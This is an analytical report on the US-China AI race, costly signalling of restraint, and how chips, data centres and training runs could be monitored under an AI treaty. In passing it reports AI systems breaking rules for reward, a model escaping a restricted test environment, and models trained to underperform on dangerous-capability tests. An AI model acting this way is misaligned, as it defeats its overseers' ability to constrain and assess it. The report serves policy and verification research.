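Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks China is not racing to build superintelligence. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If China is racing, however, the American controls are a response to a real competitor.

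In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority. There was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. More recent plans mostly support this view. According to a Transformer article that draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not pooled the country's scarce chips in one project, as a serious state attempt would probably require.

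The 2017 Chinese plan that first alarmed Washington looks modest. Its target for 2030 was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* compares this target with a 2024 commercial forecast and finds it only slightly above what China could expect from ordinary growth, and below the forecast for the United States.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also cites evidence about who told the story and why. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules.

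These motives justify suspicion, but they do not show that the story is false. The US Air Force was wrong about the missile gap, and it stood to gain from belief in one, but the refugee physicists who feared a German bomb were also wrong, and they had no such interest.

What Chinese companies say and do is better evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes that Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence in 2025. By November 2026, Chinese lab leaders were talking openly about AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but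 not yet the idea of something far beyond it.

The absence of a Chinese government plan for AGI is weaker evidence that China is not racing when companies build the leading models, and the American race did not start with a government plan either. Chinese companies spend far less than American ones, but this may reflect a shortage of chips and capital rather than a lack of interest in AGI. Chinese writers also use the language of racing. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, Zhou (2026) describes an escalating contest between models in which China is closing the gap, and an American government using $500 billion of computing infrastructure to consolidate its advantage.

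A secret state programme would not appear in any of these documents, and a plan from 2017 or even 2025 is weak evidence of what Xi believes now. But a crash programme would need enormous numbers of chips, which China does not have to spare. As of late 2026, it seems most likely that the Chinese state is not racing to superintelligence, but that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI about as fast as their chips allow. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that the race to AGI was between American companies now looks weaker than their claim about Beijing. Rendall and colleagues point out that the American government has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened the chip controls.

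### How a belief in a race can produce one

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumour that a bank is failing can lead depositors to withdraw their money and so cause the bank to fail. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The belief that China is racing could work in the same way. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to do so if the American story that it is racing becomes widely accepted.

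Beliefs about the rival can affect arguments about safety inside each country. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opened with a line about global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told the meeting the line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. Abiri describes a belief in the United States, the "Regulation Sacrifice", that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after supporters said the country would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law.

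American controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, and some analysts in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argue that earlier technology restrictions sped up Chinese progress by forcing self-reliance. A stronger Chinese chip industry then looks like proof that China was already racing.

Each side can take even the other's silence as evidence of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and he was right. American physicists had stopped publishing to keep their work from the Germans. AI companies that stop publishing for commercial reasons could give the same impression without having such a project.

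A self-fulfilling prophecy is hard to prove, because once both sides are racing nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Hawks will say the rival was always going to race. The Union of Concerned Scientists concedes that nobody can know how Chinese technology would have developed without the restrictions. Timing could help distinguish the two explanations. If Chinese plans start to mention superintelligence only after years of American talk about winning, that would favour the self-fulfilling prophecy, but not conclusively, because advances in AI could have the same effect.

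### Official fears in 2026

Beliefs about the danger changed quickly in 2026, at least in public. In July Xi compared AI to the thousand-li horse of Chinese legend, which should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's *Understanding AI Development and Governance through the Thousand-Li Horse* (2026) added that without reins such a horse might escape human control. The comparison implies that the danger is serious, but not that anyone should slow down.

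Security incidents that summer made loss of control easier to imagine. One was a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI and METR, an outside evaluator, each published an investigation in August. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported on an incident from July. Rendall and colleagues cite all three reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so brings a reward.

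In early September three Anthropic researchers said publicly that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* reported the warning within two days, in an article translated in Cowhig (2026), *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. By mid-September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming Trump-Xi meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

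Trump played down calls for a slowdown, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet later that month he and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

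The two leaders still sounded far apart in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they wanted people involved in all major military decisions. Trump's tone had changed a good deal since September, but it is less clear that his beliefs had, because he was still promising American leadership and had given no details of the guardrails.

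The strongest official language came from China. In an essay in *Qiushi*, Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint. Qing added that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, as jacquesthibs reports. Some readers took the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for a slowdown. But the journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so it was not a slip.

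### Whether shared fear helps

Fear of a common danger can lead rivals to cooperate, because each values mutual restraint more when it thinks the danger is high. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China had long avoided serious talks about its nuclear forces, and Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* suggests that worry about AI had slightly weakened this reluctance. An article in China-US Focus argues that limited cooperation on AI needs a shared understanding of the risk rather than strategic trust, which it considers unrealistic.

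The early nuclear age is less encouraging. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both had reason to fear a world full of atomic bombs, and they discussed placing atomic energy under international control. But each feared being cheated more than it feared the bomb, so the Americans would not give up their bombs until inspections were in place, and the Soviets would not accept inspections while the Americans kept their bombs.

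Each side has a selfish reason to hold back if both fear that any superintelligence could escape control, whoever builds it. But if each mainly fears the other's AI, a higher estimate of the danger gives it more reason to build superintelligence first, which is the "saviour premium" that Tan describes. Bessent's remark about dangerous Chinese models reflects the second fear. Qing is closer to the first, describing risks that cross borders and that no country can contain alone.

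Each side also has to know that the other is afraid. A Chinese leader's private worries about loss of control will not reassure Washington if it regards *Qiushi* as propaganda. Another article on *Qiushi*'s website, *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), opposes putting one country's security above that of others and proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. Cooperation on these might build some trust, but it would reveal little about whether either government would give up a lead in AI.

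Fear of AI can also increase fear of the rival. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, published a warning that governments may increasingly mistake an AI system's failure for a hostile act. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, the Chinese government would have to decide within hours whether to believe the US government's explanation.

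## Signalling: showing intentions to a rival

If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, Washington's claim that it was an accident would be hard to believe, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. A promise to hold back in an AI race is hard to believe for a similar reason. In the stag hunt table above, a side that has decided to build gets 2 if its rival holds back and only 1 if its rival builds too, so it wants the rival to hold back and will promise restraint whether or not it means to keep the promise.

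Game theorists call a statement of intent cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give private diplomatic assurances as the standard example. They think officials who stress the same aims for years reveal something about their priorities, but that talk is weak evidence when the stakes are high. A costly signal is better evidence because it is an act or commitment that would demand too great a sacrifice from an actor without the intentions it shows.

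### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make themselves believable. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they go back on their word, as Kennedy did when he announced the blockade of Cuba on television. Or they can sink costs by paying now for something like a troop mobilisation, money they can't recover whatever happens afterwards.

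In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), the political scientist Kai Quek noticed that this distinction combines the question of when the sender incurs the cost with the question of whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Answering the two questions separately gives four mechanisms instead of two. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The table uses their examples.

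| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the price depend on later behaviour? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can earn some of the money back | Investment in models that people can interpret |

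Reducible costs are the least familiar. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters to show that it is willing to fight. The shelters are expensive, but they save lives if war comes, so they make more sense for a government that really is willing to fight. Similarly, the money spent on making a model interpretable is mostly wasted unless the developer plans to look for faults before deployment.

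Quek also ran experiments on how much people believed each of the four kinds of signal. All four increased credibility when the cost was high. When the cost was low, only reducible costs were more credible than a costless statement. A small sacrifice may therefore fail to persuade a rival, even if the sender considers it large.

### When a delay is worth believing

An AI developer can gain credibility by delaying a release at its own expense. CSET's study cites Anthropic, which held back its first Claude chatbot until another company had released something similar, and classes the delay as an instalment cost. Whether a delay shows a company's intentions depends on what a less careful company would have lost by waiting.

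Suppose a careful developer and a reckless one both want a rival to slow down, and the rival will do so only if it believes the developer it faces is careful. Either developer gains 12 if the rival believes this. The careful developer loses only 1 for each month of delay, because it wanted much of the time for testing anyway, while the reckless developer loses 3.

To be believed, the careful developer would wait up to twelve months and the reckless one up to four. The careful developer would lose 6 from a six-month delay and the reckless one 18, so only the careful developer would choose it, and a rival that sees the delay can infer that the developer is careful and relax. A three-month delay can't convince the rival, because the losses would be only 3 and 9 and both types would accept them to be believed. A rival that starts out 40% confident that the developer is careful would still be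 40% confident after a three-month delay, which is below the 44% that restraint required in the stag hunt at a danger of 20%. A delay separates the two types only if the careful developer would lose less than 12 from it and the reckless one more than 12.

The careful developer must also be able to afford the delay. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the possibility that even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices while their competitors keep their old ones. If a rival sees no delay, the company may still be careful but short of money.

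Patell and Guest identify a deeper problem that arises if the winner of an AI race could gain a decisive advantage. A reckless state on course for such an advantage has more to gain from being believed than a careful one, because it plans to exploit its rival's trust. In the example, if being believed is worth 40 to the reckless developer, it will wait up to thirteen months, which is longer than the careful one can justify, so no length of delay can distinguish them. Instalment costs also fail, because the reckless side will bear them too and attack later.

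Tying hands is not much better in this case. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. Leaders are also replaced, or change their minds once they have the power. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. The United States would lose little under this arrangement if it showed restraint, but a great deal if it was aggressive. But if it were strong enough to overpower its rivals, it might also be able to take the chips back, and Patell and Guest concede that it is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

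They also point out that much less would be enough if the rival doubted either that a decisive advantage was possible or that the United States would use one to destroy it. Such doubt seems reasonable in 2026, for the reasons given earlier, so ordinary costly signals still have some value.

### The Mythos release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners (including Apple, Google and Microsoft) and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that the company also published a 244-page report on the model.

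Some observers took the restriction as a sign of caution. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found it justified in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, as did a writer for the Chinese outlet GeekPark in an article translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. Others saw it as a sales tactic. OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. A Chinese technology commentator, also translated by ChinaTalk, thought Anthropic was establishing its power to charge more before going public, and another compared the arrangement to protection money.

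The evidence for capability was good. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of its findings. The code doesn't reveal the text, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can check that the two match. A company that had found nothing could not pass that check. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

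The restriction is much better evidence that Mythos was powerful than that Anthropic would hold back when doing so was expensive. Anthropic gave up sales, and because it did not know in April how long the safeguards would take, it risked a longer and more expensive wait than it got. But on June 9, nine weeks later, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. A company interested only in publicity and higher prices might also have accepted a nine-week wait. Anthropic may also have lacked the capacity to offer a bigger model to everyone, since Claude suffered a large outage on the day of the announcement.

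ChinaTalk found Chinese technology media more respectful than cynical about the release, but China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC saw it as a threat. They said Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies run much of the same software as American ones. The partners would learn of flaws in it and fix them first, while Chinese security companies had to find them on their own. In its announcement, Anthropic also cited these hacking abilities as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. A Chinese official reading it would have learned that an American company had a powerful hacking tool, that China could not have it, and that the company wanted this to continue.

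The US government then made the signal harder to interpret. In June it stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos and Fable 5 to non-US nationals, as Fortune (2026) reported. By July it had reversed the order, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the unpredictability. After similar government pressure, OpenAI released its next models first to a small group of partners. When a government can order such restrictions, a limited release no longer shows that a company is careful, because a reckless company would have to obey too.

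### Slowing down alone

A developer that slows down without an agreement hopes that its rival will do the same. The rival will notice the delay, but may blame a failed training run or late chips. Suppose a careful company would delay its next model 80% of the time and a reckless one 50% of the time, because reckless companies have setbacks too. A rival that was 40% confident that the company was careful should be only 52% confident after seeing a delay.

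The company could rule out the innocent explanations by showing the finished model to outside evaluators before shelving it. If a reckless company would do that only 10% of the time, the estimate rises to 84%. But this would also prove that the company has the model, which may frighten the rival into speeding up. Patell and Guest find the same difficulty in government. The Pentagon could promise Congress more oversight of secret weapons derived from AI, or tighten its rules on autonomous weapons, but either step could suggest that new weapons were on the way.

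The Soviet Union tried unilateral restraint in August 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration dismissed the pause as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and was giving up little by stopping. Gorbachev extended the pause several times, which meant giving up more and made the pause harder to dismiss. The United States went on testing anyway, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. American officials wanted to test whatever the Soviet Union did, and no signal of restraint can help with a rival like that. Convincing a rival that one will hold back is useful in a stag hunt, but a rival in a prisoner's dilemma will take advantage of it.

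Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that if he slacked off or sabotaged his own company's training, other companies would still develop their models. In the same post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he said he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone. A slowdown by an American lab would have to overcome that distrust before it could influence anyone like him. The slowdown would probably need to be small enough for the lab to survive if rivals ignored it, and to come with a stated condition for continuing, as in some companies' safety commitments.

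Publishing safety research is a cheaper but less convincing way to show care. Patell and Guest observe that developers and governments already want models that follow their instructions, so spending money on this is weak evidence of restraint. Rivals can use published research to make their own systems safer, which benefits everyone, but also to catch up. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make AI safer, and it later helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. Reports of a company's own failures are more persuasive. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had escaped from a restricted test environment. A company trying only to look careful would have had reason to hide this, although the disclosure also advertised how capable the model was.

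### One message, several audiences

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown, which he said would require cooperation with China. He also called for the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions might persuade American readers who feared losing the lead to accept the slowdown, but Beijing paid more attention to them than to the call for cooperation. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The analyst Lizzi Lee asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also limited China's computing power. Amodei's appeal was also hurt by the reputation of Anthropic, which The Next Web describes as the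 most hawkish American lab on China.

Signals meant for a rival also reach allies. Fortune suggested that the June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models could push users towards Chinese models, which the US government cannot switch off once people have downloaded them. CSET similarly warns that American talk of "democratic AI" may alienate partners that do not share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy. Companies preparing to sell shares face a related problem, because investors want to hear that they are ahead, but the same claim may prompt a foreign government to speed up its own AI development.

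Private communication, official or not, avoids most of these misunderstandings. But a private promise is cheap talk again, because the public can't punish a leader for breaking a promise it didn't know about.

### Restraint that nobody can see

A rival can see troops and bomb shelters, but it can't see a decision not to train a model. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would have to believe that the AI systems it knows about could not or would not be used to destroy it, and that there are no others. They suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published documents that describe how models should behave. However, anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train this behaviour out, so the United States would also have to show that nobody had altered the model.

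In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose making military and civilian AI easier to tell apart. They want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to agree on markers such as watermarks or separate hardware for military systems. They argue that companies would join to get government contracts and avoid losing access to markets. Such markers could make some peaceful uses easier to recognise, but a state that wanted to hide a military project could run it on unmarked civilian machines. Chips and data centres are much harder to hide than software, so a developer can probably show restraint most credibly by leaving chips idle where its rival can count them.

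## Monitoring: what can be counted and inspected

Idle chips reassure a rival only if it can count them and be fairly sure there are no others. That requires monitoring. Verification means using the results to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement. Nuclear arms control has more than fifty years of experience with both, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines that experience for methods an AI treaty could borrow.

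### How nuclear monitoring worked

Nuclear monitoring starts with declarations. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Under treaties signed from 1987 onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) exchanged lists of their missiles and notified each other of changes. Even a false declaration is useful, because its details make it easier to disprove. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA later concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor.

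The first American-Soviet limits on nuclear arms, in 1972, relied almost entirely on satellites because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. Later treaties added inspections, which mostly involved counting and measuring. Some American and Soviet monitors lived beside the other country's missile factories and checked outgoing loads large enough to contain a banned missile. IAEA inspectors use seals and cameras to watch nuclear material between visits. They visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could turn the material into a bomb. They check enough random samples to have a 90–95% chance of noticing if the most sensitive material is missing.

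These methods suit nuclear weapons. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and getting them into a usable form is the hardest part of making a bomb. Missiles are large, and radar can track their test flights. The IAEA's verification budget was only about $150 million in 2022.

Baker found no case of a country trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under the IAEA's standard inspections. But those inspections missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria because they were not designed to search for undeclared sites. After Iraq came close to building a bomb, the IAEA negotiated the right to inspect almost any location in countries that accept stronger rules. The IAEA still depends on national intelligence agencies to tell it where to look.

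### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) records that Britain's draft included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed that provision. Two years later the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network that worked on germ weapons and employed 30,000 to 40,000 people.

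In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Western governments were suspicious, but they did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. *Nuclear blindness* notes that Western experts still could not visit the defence ministry's sites.

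Inspections might have failed too. Equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a small seed culture is enough to restart production after the inspectors leave.

Without monitoring, an honest country also had no good way to show that it was honest. In the late 1960s the United States ran a disinformation campaign suggesting that it had a secret germ weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The country gave up its germ weapons in 1969, but the campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped.

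A finished AI model is like the seed culture for a biological weapon because it is small and easy to copy. The chips that train it are more like enriched uranium because they are scarce and very hard to make, although they give off no radiation. Most proposals for monitoring AI therefore start with the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a register of chips to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and power monitoring to the samples inspectors take to find stray nuclear particles.

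Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking that declared uses of compute are accurately described and permitted, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They propose six layers: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle do both checks on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

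### Chip production and sales

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment and parts they require. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these few sites could record every new chip and follow it to a registered data centre. This would show how much compute each country was adding, but not what the country was using it for.

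Inspectors could check a random sample of a country's registered chips to make sure they had stayed in place. Suppose the country secretly moves 1% of them to a hidden site and inspectors check 300. The chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The sample does not need to grow with the country's total stock. But if the country moves only 0.1% of its chips, inspectors need to check about 3,000 to have the same chance.

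Sampling from the register cannot detect chips that were never registered. A country could buy them through front companies, divert them in transit or make them in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory infeasible for now, because advanced chips require such a large and complex plant. China's known factories are a more immediate problem. A register without Huawei's chips would miss a growing share of Chinese compute, but including them would require China to let foreign inspectors into an industry it is building to escape foreign pressure.

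Governments already license chip exports, but an international chip register is only a proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. At roughly a kilowatt each, including cooling, a million chips would use as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. That would be hard to hide in one place, but the chips could be spread over a hundred sites of 10,000 each.

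### Data centres and power use

Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so they need cooling equipment that often makes them identifiable in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how visible sites of different sizes would be, with size measured as the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large |
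|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled units, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | No direct estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning, on a site that fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

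How much it matters that a site of 10,000 chips could escape notice depends on what an agreement forbids. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a site with 10,000 of them would pass the lowest limit in three days but need eight years to pass the highest. Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing the highest limit. But a hundred hidden sites could pass even that limit in about a month if they could train one model together without losing much efficiency.

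A country could make a data centre harder to find by putting it underground or inside a factory, and Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips are possible. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the seabed, though it is unclear whether anyone could build a data centre there large enough to train a leading model. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have built underwater data centres, and hiring one of them would create potential witnesses.

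Electricity records are another source, if the utility or the government will share them. Steady power use day and night could indicate a data centre, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, and a site with its own generators would not appear in a utility's records. Satellite monitoring already exists and needs nobody's permission, but Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for only 15% of the world's leading AI chips.

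### Large training runs

After finding a data centre, monitors still have to work out whether its chips are training a forbidden model, serving customers or forecasting the weather. Under one method, the developer would declare each large training run and save copies of the model along the way. It would give inspectors a cryptographic hash of each copy, so that it could not change the copies later without being detected. Anthropic has used hashes in this way to record software flaws it had found. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on computers that both sides trust. If the results matched the saved copies, the declared run had probably taken place.

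Inspectors would also have to check that the chips had done no undeclared work. Power meters could show that the chips had used more electricity than the declared work needed, and taps on the network could pick up unexplained traffic. These measurements are imprecise. If the estimate of total work could be off by 5%, a developer with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. A developer might also fake records of a run that never happened, or disguise a forbidden run as a permitted one.

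Chips that kept a signed record of their own work would make monitoring more exact, as long as nobody could tamper with them. The security record of existing chips is discouraging. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official rating. Replacing insecure chips would cost about $120 billion for 4 million H100s, according to Baker and colleagues.

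Separate devices would avoid some of these problems because engineers could attach them to existing machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such devices might be ready after several months of focused work, whereas new security features in chips would take years to spread. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that passes between a cluster of chips and the outside world. This would provide evidence of what a known cluster had done but would not help to find a hidden one.

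Secrecy is a serious obstacle to such inspection. Anyone who can read a model's weights can steal the model, so developers and governments will not want a rival's inspectors near the weights. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem and counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design. Harack and colleagues propose that both sides build and guard a neutral data centre, which would run the tests on encrypted models and release only the results.

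Leading chips already have features for computing on data that their operator cannot read, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried them out with Anthropic in confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues caution that much of the verification technology still needs to be built or tested against determined attackers. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules on what data centres compute were not yet verifiable, but would be after five years of serious effort. They warn that without political will, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable.

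An agreement could make inspection easier by allowing large training runs only in certain places. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan analyses, would confine training to audited clusters, so a large run anywhere else would be a violation whatever its purpose.

### Deployed models

The simplest way to monitor a rival's public model is to use it. Chinese open-weight models are easy to examine, since an American laboratory can download one and run any test it likes. Outside testers of a closed American model normally see only its answers. In either case, testers learn what the released version can do, but nothing about models that a company or an army uses in private.

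A dishonest developer could also recognise the testers and send their questions to a safer model. To guard against this, inspectors could check whether the declared model reproduces a random sample of logged answers. This is difficult because small differences in how chips do arithmetic can change a model's answers.

Even with full access to the right model, inspectors may not be able to tell whether it is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards, while AI has no test for harmful behaviour that all experts would accept. A developer might also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. Tests of public models are now routine, but they are better at finding a capability than at proving a model lacks it.

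Rules on AI-enabled weapons are the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification even after five years of work. The devices move around, and armed forces do not want a rival to learn how the devices work. Biden and Xi's agreement to keep people in control of nuclear weapons is therefore much harder to verify than a limit on data centres would be.

### Staff and whistleblowers

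People can reveal things that sensors would miss, such as the purpose of a project or the existence of a secret site. Monitors could pay for information, protect the people who provide it, and interview employees regularly so that an employer cannot tell who has revealed something. Intelligence agencies can also recruit spies or intercept messages without the other side's cooperation.

A large AI project has many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who build and maintain data centres. If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%.

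Biopreparat shows how misleading this calculation can be. It employed tens of thousands of people for 15 years before a senior defector exposed its scale. Few of them may have known the full purpose of their work, and they all feared the same secret police, so their chances of talking were low and far from independent. A state could also restrict a secret AI project to a small group of loyal people, which could shrink further as AI takes over more of the research.

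Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so they could start sooner than most hardware-based monitoring. They would work best in countries where employees can speak to a foreign inspector without fear, so they would work unevenly under an agreement between the United States and China. Governments already use national intelligence, but a government that accuses its rival on the basis of secret sources may struggle to convince anyone else.

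### False alarms

Suppose monitors inspect 200 data centres, and four of them (2%) are hiding a forbidden training run. Inspections flag 90% of the violating sites and 5% of the compliant ones. On average, they flag 3.6 violating sites and 9.8 compliant ones, so only about 27% of the roughly 13 flagged sites are hiding a forbidden run.

This happens because innocent sites far outnumber guilty ones. The better countries behave, the larger the share of accusations that are false. If only one of the 200 sites were guilty, a flagged site would have an 8% chance of being the guilty one.

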